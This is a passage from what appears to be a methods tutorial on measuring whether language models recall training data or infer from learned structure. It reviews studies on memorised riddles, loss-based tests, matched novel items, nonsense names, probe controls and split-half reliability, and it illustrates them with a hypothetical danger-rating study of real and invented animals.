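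A model may have trained on an item that fails such a test. Cooper and colleagues also measured the probability Llama 3.1 assigned to each stretch of several books in its training data, and compared each book's results with those for a newer book by the same author. Stretches covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the newer book, but only one stretch of *Killer Instinct* was. The model had trained on both books, but a researcher who relied on this test alone would have labelled *Killer Instinct* as novel.

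### Scoring memory item by item

A continuation test can also show how much a model's performance depends on memory. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

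Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, so the altered riddles were not simply harder. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models responded as if there were still a trick.

To test whether the models remembered the original riddles, the team gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked them to continue it exactly. They chose 40% after a pilot study in which 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and 60% left little to produce except a stock question such as "How is that possible?"

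They scored the continuations with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. The models varied widely:

| Model | Mean text overlap | Near-verbatim | Originals correct | Altered correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
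| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.57 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.48 | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The riddles varied too. All nine models completed one about an echo near-verbatim, and no model did so for some of the others.

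Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the originals, but this could just mean that stronger models are better at both. Fascendini and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to estimate how a model's odds of answering a riddle correctly change with its overlap score for that riddle. The regression allowed for overall differences between models and between riddles.

When the score rose by one standard deviation, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high (95% interval 1.10 to 1.84), and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). An 80% chance of solving an original would therefore rise to about 85%, and a 50% chance of solving an altered version would fall to about 43%.

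This is good evidence of recall because the two effects go in opposite directions. If a high score only meant that a riddle was easy, it should have predicted better answers to both versions. But remembering a riddle did not always lead to the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the most near-verbatim completions and still solved 86% of the altered versions. The study also had no newly written riddles to show how much overlap a model can achieve by guessing, so a score of 0.35 may reflect little more than knowing how riddles usually go.

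### Why low loss does not prove exposure

Some tests of memory use loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. Training reduces loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss can suggest that a text was in the training data, but does not prove it.

The Hubble models allow a clean test of this idea. Wei and colleagues checked how well loss separated inserted passages from passages they had left out, using little-read books and the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation:

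| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

Loss is excellent for detecting sentences that were repeated many times in training, but nearly useless for detecting those that appeared only once. In ordinary training data, heavily repeated sentences also tend to be famous, and famous sentences may be easy to predict for reasons other than repetition.

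Nik Khah tried to separate exposure from ease of prediction by running the same sentence through two models. The study used 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels and counted the copies of each in the data behind OLMo-2 and Pythia. For each sentence, it compared two quantities:

loss difference = loss in OLMo-2 − loss in Pythia

exposure difference = log(copies for OLMo-2 + 1) − log(copies for Pythia + 1)

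If exposure lowers loss, the loss difference between the two models should fall as their exposure difference rises. Most of what makes a sentence easy or hard cancels out, because both losses are for the same sentence.

However, OLMo-2 might predict Herman Melville's prose better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to the number of copies of *Moby Dick*. Nik Khah therefore subtracted each book's average from both quantities to compare sentences only within the same book. The rank correlation was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion weights, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variance in the loss difference (0.084² ≈ 0.007). For the models with 12 to 13 billion weights, the correlation was −0.065 and not statistically significant.

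Comparing whole books gave very different results, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.49, but these were based on only six points. If they reflected memory, the effect should have been stronger in the larger models, which memorise more, but it was apparently weaker. The models' different strengths with particular authors seem a better explanation, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure. A study of animals could have the same problem if most of its common animals were African mammals and most of its rare ones were fish, so comparing common mammals with rare ones would be safer.

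Nik Khah also examined a popular shortcut, making unseen sentences by changing one word of a real one. The models had a lower loss on the original in over 90% of pairs. But the gap in loss was about the same, within noise, whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so it mostly reflected how well the original word fitted the sentence. The gap grew with model size in a way that suggested memory only when the original had appeared more than roughly a thousand times.

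The copy counts left out reprints with different punctuation, and errors like these weaken correlations, so the true effect of exposure may be somewhat larger than 1%. Even so, a low loss alone can't show that a text was in the model's training data.

### A procedure for labelling the animals

The researcher can combine these methods. She first searches the model's training data for every invented name and every sentence she plans to use. If that data is secret, she has to search the web and public text collections instead. She then replaces any invented animal whose name already belongs to a creature.

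She then tests what the model can recall about each of the 80 animals. She gives it only the name and asks ten multiple-choice questions about where the animal lives, what it eats and so on. None of the questions are about danger, because she should not select animals by the property she wants to study. She decides the right answers for the invented animals beforehand, so the model's scores on them show how well it does by guessing.

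Suppose the hippopotamus scores 10, the tapir 7 and a little-known shrew 3, while the best of the 40 invented animals scores 4 (all figures are made up). The hippopotamus and the tapir score above every invented animal, so they count as known. The shrew may have been in the model's training data, but its score doesn't distinguish it from an invented animal, so she drops it. She should settle on this rule before she looks at any curves. After applying it, she should check that the known and novel sets still have a similar spread of danger ratings, because the obscure animals she drops may be mostly harmless.

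Finally, she keeps the scores instead of reducing them to two labels, because two labels would hide the difference between the tapir and the hippopotamus. If the training data is open, she can use the logarithm of each name's count in the data as a second score. She can then test whether the danger probe is more accurate for animals the model recalls better, much as Fascendini and colleagues did with their riddles.

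## Designing novel items that match the known ones

An animal can be novel to the model without being a fair match for a known one. Ideally, the drellin and the hippopotamus would differ only in whether they appeared in the model's training data, but something else always differs too. For instance, an invented name looks odd, and an invented description may be vaguer than a real one. Researchers have five main ways to make novel items. Generally, the more closely a method matches novel items to known ones, the more easily the model can recall something relevant to the novel ones.

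### Renaming a known item

Changing only the name of a known item gives the closest match. For example, replacing "hippopotamus" with the invented name "drellin" throughout a text produces two versions with the same information and style.

The model may still recognise the item. In the running example, a heavy river animal that charges at boats is obviously a hippopotamus, whatever its name, so a model could identify it from the description and recall that hippopotamuses are dangerous. The researcher can check for this by removing the name and asking the model which animal the sentence describes. If it keeps naming the same one, she needs a description that fits several animals. "A heavy animal that charges when surprised" fits a hippopotamus, a rhinoceros or a buffalo. A model that infers danger from that sentence is using what it knows about heavy, charging animals in general, which counts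 as learned structure.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used renaming on a much larger scale in *MemGym*, which tests systems that help AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) keep notes on what they have read. In one part of the test, the agent has to link several facts from research documents. A question is useless here if the model can answer it from its training alone, so the team had a language model list the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in the material and make up a substitute for each. A program then made the same substitutions throughout the questions, answers and documents.

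Before this change, leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 without any notes. Xu and colleagues write that the score then dropped to near zero, but their main results support this only for the longest questions:

| Facts to link | Score without notes | Score with the best note-keeping system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.290 | 0.555 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.009 | 0.518 |

Questions that link three or four facts make up 90% of the set, so for most questions the model still had some success without notes. Lucky guesses or lenient marking by the language model that graded the answers could explain this. The tested model may also have recognised some of the research from details that the substitutions left unchanged. The scores from before the renaming come from earlier runs, so other changes may also have contributed to the drop. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same questions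 with the original and the substitute names, and change nothing else.

### Recombining known parts

A novel item can also be a new combination of familiar parts. "Marsh leopard" consists of ordinary English words and looks like a real animal's name, so the model should process it much as it processes "snow leopard". But the training data contains a lot about leopards, so if the probe rates the marsh leopard as dangerous, the word "leopard" is enough to explain the rating. This method suits questions about how a model combines parts, but it suits the danger study only if the parts carry no information about danger.

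Researchers can also be wrong about which parts are new. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky made this point about a grammar test in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (2022). The test shows the model a word in only one grammatical role during training, such as subject, and then checks whether the model can handle it as an object. This works for a model trained only on the test's own sentences, but a model already trained on huge amounts of web text has seen these ordinary English words in both roles.

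When Kim and colleagues replaced the words with made-up strings, or with new tokens that had untrained vectors, the models did worse, so earlier results had overstated how well they could generalise. Some of the drop may have come from the strangeness of the replacements, since a model could struggle with an untrained vector in any role. Similarly, a low score for an invented animal like the drellin may mean that the model can't infer danger, or that the name disrupts its reading of the rest of the sentence.

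### Inventing a name and a description

An item invented from scratch has no real counterpart for the model to recognise or for researchers to match it with, so researchers have to match the known and novel sets as wholes, by style and subject. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, write their made-up events in stages. It first produced a short premise, using a year and some unusual words that the prompt supplied to add variety. It then expanded the premise into an outline of people, places and other details, and wrote up the outline in five styles, including a news article, an encyclopedia entry and a blog post. The team steered it away from science fiction because they wanted documents that could pass for ordinary web text.

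With this method, a model can use general knowledge to guess some answers. If an invented town holds a harvest festival, for example, the festival is probably in autumn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o answer every question with and without the document, and their multiple-choice tests used only questions that it could not answer without the document. Before training their models, they also checked that these could complete almost none of the documents word for word. Both precautions are sensible, but the first covers only GPT-4o, and another model might guess better.

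The animal study can use the same two-step check. People who see only the name "drellin" should be unable to tell how dangerous the animal is, while people who also read the description should largely agree on its danger.

### Writing a new case or using a recent one

A fourth method keeps the type of problem and changes the details. Nunes and colleagues used it for their stories about rule-breaking. Each set contained 16 stories, made from four rules and four ways of behaving under each rule. These are the stories about a restaurant that bans dogs:

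| What the customer violates | Published story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
| Wording only | Derek, who is blind, brings a guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a service dog |
| Purpose only | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| Neither | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh takes a friend to lunch |

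This design pairs each new story with a published one, so the researchers could compare the effects of wording and purpose across the two sets. For human participants, the estimated effect of breaking a rule's wording fell from 3.08 in the published stories to 2.78 in the new ones. For the four models, it fell from a range of 3.08–4.2 to 2.62–3.54. The effect of breaking a rule's purpose rose in the models, from a range of 1.7–2.56 to 2.43–3.19.

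Small differences in wording could explain some of this. In the published version, the restaurant's rule is meant to stop pets disturbing customers. In the new version, it is meant to stop noisy interruptions, and the offending animals are described as noisy or squawking. This wording makes the link between the animals' behaviour and the rule's purpose explicit, which may have led both people and models to give the purpose more weight.

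A model can still rely on recall for the new stories because each one closely matches a published story. A model that has memorised the gist of Derek and his guide dog could apply the same verdict to Louis and his service dog without reasoning about rules. The new stories therefore rule out word-for-word recall, but not the reuse of a remembered case. A researcher could prevent this by writing a rule with no published counterpart, perhaps one against drones in a library, but would lose the close match that makes the two sets comparable.

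Novel items also stop being novel over time. The training data of the four models ended by May 2024, before the team had finished the study, but all the stories are now online and later models may have been trained on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by releasing the code that generates their events, so that anyone can produce a new set.

The last option is to use real material from after the training cut-off. This text is as natural as the known material, but the researcher has little control over its subject. For example, an animal study could use newly described species, but most of these are insects or other small creatures, so few would be dangerous. Their names would also contain clues, because the training data would cover vipers even if it didn't include a new species of viper.

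Researchers reusing items from these studies need to be careful because the studies use "fictional" in different senses. Xu and colleagues use "fictionalization" to mean giving real research false names. Kirchenbauer and colleagues invented their fictional events, while Dies and colleagues' fictional statements come from well-known stories. Only the invented events are entirely novel. The well-known stories are known items, and the renamed research falls somewhere in between.

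### A grid of conditions

The researcher can separate recall from inference by varying the name and the description independently. Four conditions combine a known or novel name with an informative or empty description. The empty description contains no information about danger but keeps the sentence the same length. A fifth condition pairs a known name with a description that contradicts what the model has learned about the animal.

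| Condition | Example | If the model relies on recall, the probe's readings | If the model relies on learned structure, they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known name alone | The hippopotamus, an animal that somebody described last week. | match the ratings | show no relation to the ratings |
| Known name with description | The hippopotamus, a heavy animal that charges when surprised. | match the ratings | match the ratings |
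| Novel name with description | The drellin, a heavy animal that charges when surprised. | show no relation to the ratings | match the ratings |
| Novel name alone | The drellin, an animal that somebody described last week. | show no relation to the ratings | show no relation to the ratings |
| Known name with contrary description | The hippopotamus, a light animal that hides when surprised. | follow the name | follow the description |

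The condition that pairs a known name with its description is essential because it provides the curve for known animals, even though it can't distinguish the two explanations. Replacing the known name with a novel one, and changing nothing else, provides the curve for novel animals.

Giving the model a known name without a description shows how well it can recall how dangerous the animal is. If the readings are as accurate for "hippopotamus" with an empty description as with an informative one, the model may not be using the description at all. A model that can both recall danger and infer it from a description should succeed with known names alone and with described novel animals, though perhaps at different layers.

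Presenting an invented name without its description is a control. Neither explanation predicts success here, because the model has been told nothing about the animal and has nothing to recall. If the readings for these names still correlate with the ratings of the descriptions paired with them elsewhere in the study, the names themselves must contain clues to those ratings.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used nonsense words as a similar control. They had language models write 50 paraphrases of each of nine short emotional stories, then averaged the hidden states for each story. They took the main direction along which the nine averages differed as the direction for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. Without further training, this direction separated positive from negative film reviews with a score of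 0.832, where guessing gives 0.5. The score fell to chance when nonsense words replaced the real ones.

This result makes it unlikely that sentence length or punctuation produced the original score. But it can't show whether the model recalled the pleasantness of words such as "delightful" or worked out the reviewer's opinion, because nonsense words remove the basis for both. The animal study avoids this limitation by adding a condition with a nonsense name and a description in ordinary English.

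### When the name and the description disagree

The contrary descriptions put recall and inference in direct competition, much as the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues did.

People's ratings of a contradictory sentence would be hard to interpret, since some raters would go by the hippopotamus and others by the hiding. The researcher should therefore have one group rate the names and another rate the descriptions. At each layer, she can then estimate how much each of them contributes to the probe's reading:

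reading = a × (name rating) + b × (description rating) + constant

Recall predicts a large a and a b near zero, and learned structure predicts the opposite. Suppose that people rate the name "hippopotamus" at 8 for danger and "rabbit" at 2, and the charging description at 8 and the hiding description at 2. At one layer, the probe gives these readings (all figures are invented):

| | Charges when surprised (8) | Hides when surprised (2) |
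|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus (8) | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Rabbit (2) | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Changing the name from rabbit to hippopotamus raises the reading by 1.8, whichever description follows. The name ratings differ by 6 points, so a is 1.8/6, or 0.3. Changing the description raises the reading by 3.6, so b is 0.6. At this layer the description counts for twice as much as the name, but the model still uses both. Plotting a and b for all 12 layers would give one curve for the name's influence and one for the description's.

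All four combinations are necessary. If every description contradicted its name, dangerous names would always come with harmless descriptions. The researcher could then see which of the two had more influence, but couldn't measure the effect of each separately.

A contradictory sentence is also false, and the model may represent this in a way that changes the probe's reading. The drellin sentences don't have this problem, since nothing about the drellin can contradict what the model has learned. The conflict condition therefore works best as a supplement to the comparison between known and novel names. Setting the sentences in a story, where a hippopotamus can plausibly be timid, might also help.

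### What to match

Within the grid, the known and novel animals should be alike in five respects:

- The name should split into the same number of tokens. Famous animals often have short, common names that may be a single token, while an invented name usually splits into several. The researcher should count the pieces with the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.
- The whole sentence should contain the same number of tokens.
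- The sentence should have the same frame, with the same word order and punctuation. Because she measures at the last token, every sentence should also end with the same token, such as a full stop.
- The description should give the same amount of information about the animal's danger.
- The danger ratings should have the same average and the same spread.

The spread is easy to overlook, but it has a large effect on correlations. Suppose the probe's reading equals the human rating plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the ratings and e is the standard deviation of the errors, the expected correlation between readings and ratings is

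r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a probe's predictions have errors of 1.5 points, their correlation with the actual ratings would be 0.86 for a set of known animals whose ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5. For a set of invented animals that are all moderately dangerous, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation would be 0.55. The probe is equally accurate for both sets, but anyone comparing the correlations would conclude that it works much better for the known animals.

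*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a collection of short texts for studying how language models represent emotion, is a good example of matching the information. A probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word "furious". The collection therefore includes 192 stories that evoke emotions through events, without naming them. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and structure. In one pair, a man looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, his brother has secretly emptied the account, and in the neutral version, the balance has grown by four per cent. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

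Keeman checked the stories against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that contained them. A classifier trained to recognise emotions picked the right one for only 5.2% of the final stories, compared with 82.5% of ordinary texts that name the emotion. However, a simple tool that scores individual words as positive or negative could still detect a difference between the emotional stories and their twins, because the emotional stories contained more words such as "died" and "wrong". A probe could use such words to separate the two sets, so the collection removes the most obvious confound but not every difference in vocabulary.

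In the danger study, the descriptions should never use "dangerous" or "deadly", but the model may also have learned to associate "charges" with danger. If so, the probe could rate the drellin correctly from that one word. A pair of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings can test this. "An animal that chases people" and "an animal that people chase" should give different readings if the model represents who is in danger, and similar readings if the probe only detects the word "chase".

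Keeman also includes 48 vivid descriptions of unemotional scenes, such as a lathe cutting brass. If a probe responds to these too, it is detecting vivid writing. The equivalent for the danger study would be striking but harmless animals, such as one that glows purple and sings at night.

### When two sets differ at the first layer

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how hard a mismatch can be to remove. The study tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, represents reasoning questions differently from factual recall questions. Its first version compared difficult maths problems with short trivia questions. The maths problems were so much longer that length alone could separate the two sets almost perfectly.

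Nabi first tried pairing questions of nearly equal length, but this left only 20 examples. He then pooled two collections of maths problems and two of trivia, almost 100,000 questions after removing duplicates, and selected 200 of each type with similar distributions of length. The scores below show how well various classifiers separated the two types, and guessing again gives 0.5:

| What the classifier used | Score |
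|---|---|
| Length, before matching | 0.994 |
| Length, after matching | 0.66 |
| Words in the question, after matching | 0.991 |
| One direction in the hidden states, first layer | about 0.992 |
| One direction in the hidden states, best layer | 1.000 |
| Hidden states with random labels | 0.48 |

Matching the lengths removed most of the information in length, but vocabulary still distinguished the two types. The hidden states at the first layer distinguished them about as well as the words alone, and Nabi plausibly suggests that this early signal reflects vocabulary and format. He also argues that the perfect score at later layers shows that the hidden states contain more than word choice. But with 400 questions and a word-based score of 0.991, there is hardly any room to show this. The study covers one very small model, but the problem it illustrates is general.

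If a probe can separate the known and novel animals almost perfectly at the first layer, the most likely cause is a difference in the text, because the familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found build up over several layers.

Before recording any hidden states, the researcher should test whether simple classifiers can tell the known animals from the novel ones. She can train one on the number of tokens in each name, another on the letters in the names, and a third on the descriptions with the names removed. If both sets use the same descriptions, the third can only score 0.5. If either of the others scores well on animals left out of its training, she needs to match the names more closely.

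### Are invented names neutral?

Even when a novel name has the same number of tokens as a known one, its sound or spelling may suggest something about the animal. Two recent studies of nonsense words seem to disagree about whether such suggestions affect language models.

In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (Zhao, 2026), three language models rated thousands of nonsense words on nine scales, including size, weight, speed and pleasantness. The words came in pairs that differed in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", with about 20 pairs for each of 220 letter contrasts. The models' ratings differed on at least one scale for 218 of the 220 contrasts. The models rated words with "i" as small, bright and fast, and words with "o" as large, dark and heavy.

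People shared many of these impressions. Zhao first tested English speakers on pairs of words for which the models had shown strong and consistent preferences. When asked which of two words sounded bigger, for example, they chose the one the models predicted 85.3% of the time. In a second experiment covering all 220 contrasts, agreement was 65.7%, still clearly above chance. The effect also carried over between word pairs with the same letter contrast, so it depended mainly on the letters.

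Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found much less sensitivity. They gave five language models an Italian word, such as the word for alcoholism, and asked which of two nonsense words was closer to it in meaning. The models agreed with individual Italian speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one result was significantly above chance. An older program, fastText, reached 66.3%. It represents any string, real or invented, by combining vectors for its overlapping groups of letters. When the task was reversed, matching a nonsense word with one of two real words, the best language model reached 59.7% and fastText 58.1%.

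Both findings could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao asked for broad impressions and averaged them over many words, which can reveal a slight but consistent tendency. Chen and colleagues asked for a more specific connection between a nonsense word and a real one, and tested only 50 items. The models' answers on this task were barely consistent across runs. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 32% of the items in the first experiment, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

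Disagreement among the human speakers also limited how high any model could score. Judging by the disagreement that Chen and colleagues report, a model that always chose the more popular answer would have agreed with individual speakers at most about 71% of the time. And fastText had an advantage because the original experimenters had used it to decide which words were related.

Chen and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the weak results. The first is that most of the models trained mainly on English. The only one above chance in the first experiment was Minerva, which trained on Italian as a main language. The second is how models split words. GPT-4o divides "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian diminutive ending, but it divides "silargloipe" into four meaningless fragments. A language model may miss a hint that its tokenizer has split, whereas one of fastText's overlapping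 letter groups would still contain it.

A single invented name therefore probably gives the model little information, but 40 names with a shared tendency could have a measurable effect. This is a particular risk in the danger study, because someone who invents a fierce animal may give it a fierce name. In Zhao's second experiment, when a pair included one of the six rarest letters, such as "z", "x" or "k", people chose the word with the rarer letter as the spikier one 80.8% of the time. If the dangerous animals had names like "krazzok" and the harmless ones had names like "lumino", a probe might succeed without using the descriptions.

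The researcher can generate the names with a program such as Wuggy, which makes strings that follow the spelling patterns of a chosen language. She should then check how the tokenizer splits each name and reject any with a meaningful part. "Drellosaurus" would be associated with dinosaurs, and "wolvern" might be associated with wolves. She should also have people rate how dangerous the remaining names sound, without seeing descriptions, and drop those with extreme ratings.

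Finally, she should assign the names to the descriptions at random, then make a second version of the set with the names swapped between dangerous and harmless animals. The drellin charges when surprised in one version and hides in the other. If the model associates the name "drellin" with danger, that association affects a dangerous animal and a harmless one equally, so averaging the two versions cancels it out.

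## Measuring the two curves and the ceiling on their agreement

The researcher now has two matched sets of animals and needs to measure a curve for each. To do this, she has to train a danger probe without favouring either set. She also has to work out how closely the two noisy curves would agree if their true shapes were identical.

### Which animals should train the probe

She needs extra animals for training, say 100 known and 100 invented, besides the 80 she will test. She can train the probe on the known ones, the invented ones or both. Training one probe on each kind and testing both probes on both kinds gives four results at every layer:

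| | Tested on known animals | Tested on novel animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on known animals | Success fits either recall or learned structure | Success means the probe found a danger signal that does not depend on having met the animal |
| Trained on novel animals | Success means the signal found in novel animals is present in known ones too | Success means the model infers danger from descriptions |

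Each cell is an ordinary probing test, although no published study seems to have reported all four for known and invented items.

If a probe trained on known animals also succeeds on novel ones, that is good evidence of learned structure. Failure is harder to interpret. In the training sentences, an animal's name and description usually agree about whether it is dangerous. The hippopotamus, for example, is dangerous and is described as charging when surprised. The probe can rely on whichever signal is easier to read. If that signal is danger recalled from the name, the probe may fail on the novel drellin even though the model represents it as dangerous based on its description.

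A probe trained on invented animals can settle this, because it can learn only from their descriptions. If it works on other invented animals, the model infers danger. If it fails, either the model doesn't infer danger in a form that a linear probe can read or 100 training animals were too few. If each probe works on its own kind of animal but not on the other, the model represents danger along different directions in the two sets.

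To measure the two curves, she should use one probe trained on equal numbers of known and novel items, with matched danger ratings. Separate probes, each tuned to its own set, could hide a real difference. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues ran into this problem in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), where they used the hidden states of 15 models to predict people's brain activity. They picked the best layer for each model and tuned the regression separately for each part of the data. The models then performed about equally well, which the team attributed to the procedure's flexibility.

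### Keeping training and test items apart

With only 200 training animals and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, a probe can match even random ratings perfectly, so the researcher has to score it on animals left out of training. When items are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. Ryskina and colleagues divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. They chose the size of the penalty using only the training parts.

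In the matched design, the animals used to train the probe need different descriptions, as well as different names, from those used to test it. The hippopotamus and the drellin share a description, so a probe trained on the drellin may respond to "a heavy animal that charges when surprised" when tested on the hippopotamus.

### When the probe does the memorising

A probe can also memorise, which is a different problem from memorisation by the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, devised control tasks to detect it. Their main example was a probe that reads a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might get label 7 in every sentence, for no reason. No rule of language connects the words to their labels, so a probe that predicts the labels in new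 sentences must have memorised them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular probes had low selectivity. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is one reason to prefer them. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. Part of a curve's shape can therefore come from how easily the probe memorises at each layer.

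*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity after testing a method that reads a property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 74.5% of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels prevent the representation from contributing to the control score. The objection seems fair, because a hidden state that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to look up an arbitrary label.

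*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer message, so the score reflects the effort needed to predict the labels as well as the accuracy. According to the paper, this avoids the need to tune the probe's settings for selectivity.

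In the animal study, giving each animal a random rating would test very little. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in training and testing, but the researcher's test animals are all new, so a probe trained on the random ratings should fail on them however much it has memorised. The control is still worth running, because success would mean that something had leaked from the training set into the test set.

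A more useful control tests whether the probe relies on a shortcut, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The paper's probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct the model's direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

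Familiarity is the likely shortcut for the danger probe. The researcher can shuffle the ratings among the known training animals, shuffle them separately among the invented ones, and retrain. The retrained probe can still use any difference in average danger between the two groups, but not the danger of individual animals. She should repeat this at every layer with several shuffles. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles and three versions of each model. On a task where guessing gives 0.5, the average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 with no pattern across layers, while the real probes scored 0.9997 or better. When the control is this flat, memorisation by the probe can't explain the shape of the real curve.

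*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. The model could still be recalling that property, so high selectivity doesn't replace the test on invented animals.

### Splitting a set in half

Once she has trained the probe, the researcher correlates its readings with the human ratings at each layer, separately for the 40 known and the 40 novel animals, which gives the two curves. A different 40 known animals would have produced a slightly different curve. To find out how different, she compares the set with itself:

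1. Divide the 40 known animals at random into two groups of 20.
2. Compute a curve of 12 points from each group.
3. Correlate the two curves across the 12 layers.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.
5. Do the same for the 40 novel animals.

Any single division may, by chance, give an unusually high or low estimate, so studies often use hundreds of divisions. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 in their work on nonsense words.

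Correlating two curves compares only their shapes. If one curve is 0.2 lower than the other at every layer, the correlation is still perfect, so the researcher has to compare their heights separately.

The noise estimate has to include the effect of choosing different animals, because the animals differ between the two sides of the main comparison. Splitting repeated prompts would leave this effect out. If she wrote six versions of every sentence and compared the curve from three of them with the curve from the other three, both halves would contain the same 40 animals. If the hippopotamus produced an odd bump at layer 5, the bump would appear in both curves and make them look more reliable. Repeating exactly the same prompt would be even worse, because the hidden states would be identical apart from rounding and the correlation would be almost 1.

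Splitting repeated answers is right for other research questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) studied what happens when irrelevant text, such as a long string of made-up words, precedes a test question. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on some individual questions rose or fell sharply. They asked whether the same questions shifted in different models. Every model received the same questions, so chance could make two models disagree only through the sampled answers. The researchers therefore split each question's repeated answers into halves and kept all the questions in both.

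The researcher must train the probe on animals from outside both halves. If she trained it on one half, the probe would overfit to that half and score better on it, so the two curves would differ for a reason unrelated to the animals. If she trained it on all 40, both curves would show the same overfitting. Overfitting can vary from layer to layer, so it could give the two curves a similar shape and make the set look more reliable than it is.

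Even with separate training animals, the split-half comparison leaves out noise from the probe itself. A different 200 training animals would produce a slightly different probe, but both halves use the same one. This matters little if the known and novel curves also share that probe. If she used a separate probe for each set, each probe's quirks would affect both halves of its own set but not the other set, and the ceiling would be too high. She can check how much this matters by retraining the probe on different animals and repeating the analysis.

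### Correcting for the smaller sets

The correlation between two halves understates the reliability of the full curve, because each half contains only 20 of the 40 animals. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this.

Let S be the variance of the true curve across layers, in other words how much it rises and falls. Let N be the variance of the noise in a curve from 20 animals. The two halves have the true curve in common but not the noise, so their expected correlation is approximately

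r = S / (S + N)

Using twice as many animals halves the variance of the noise. The reliability of the full curve is therefore

reliability = S / (S + N/2)

The first equation gives N = S(1 − r)/r. Putting this into the second gives

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Suppose the average correlation between halves is 0.80 for the known animals and 0.60 for the novel ones (both figures are invented). The corrected values are:

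| | Correlation between halves | Calculation | Reliability of the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known animals | 0.80 | 1.60 / 1.80 | 0.889 |
| Novel animals | 0.60 | 1.20 / 1.60 | 0.75 |

She should average the correlations first and then correct the average, because the formula turns strongly negative correlations into extreme values. A correlation of −0.9 from a single unlucky split would become −18 and could ruin the average.

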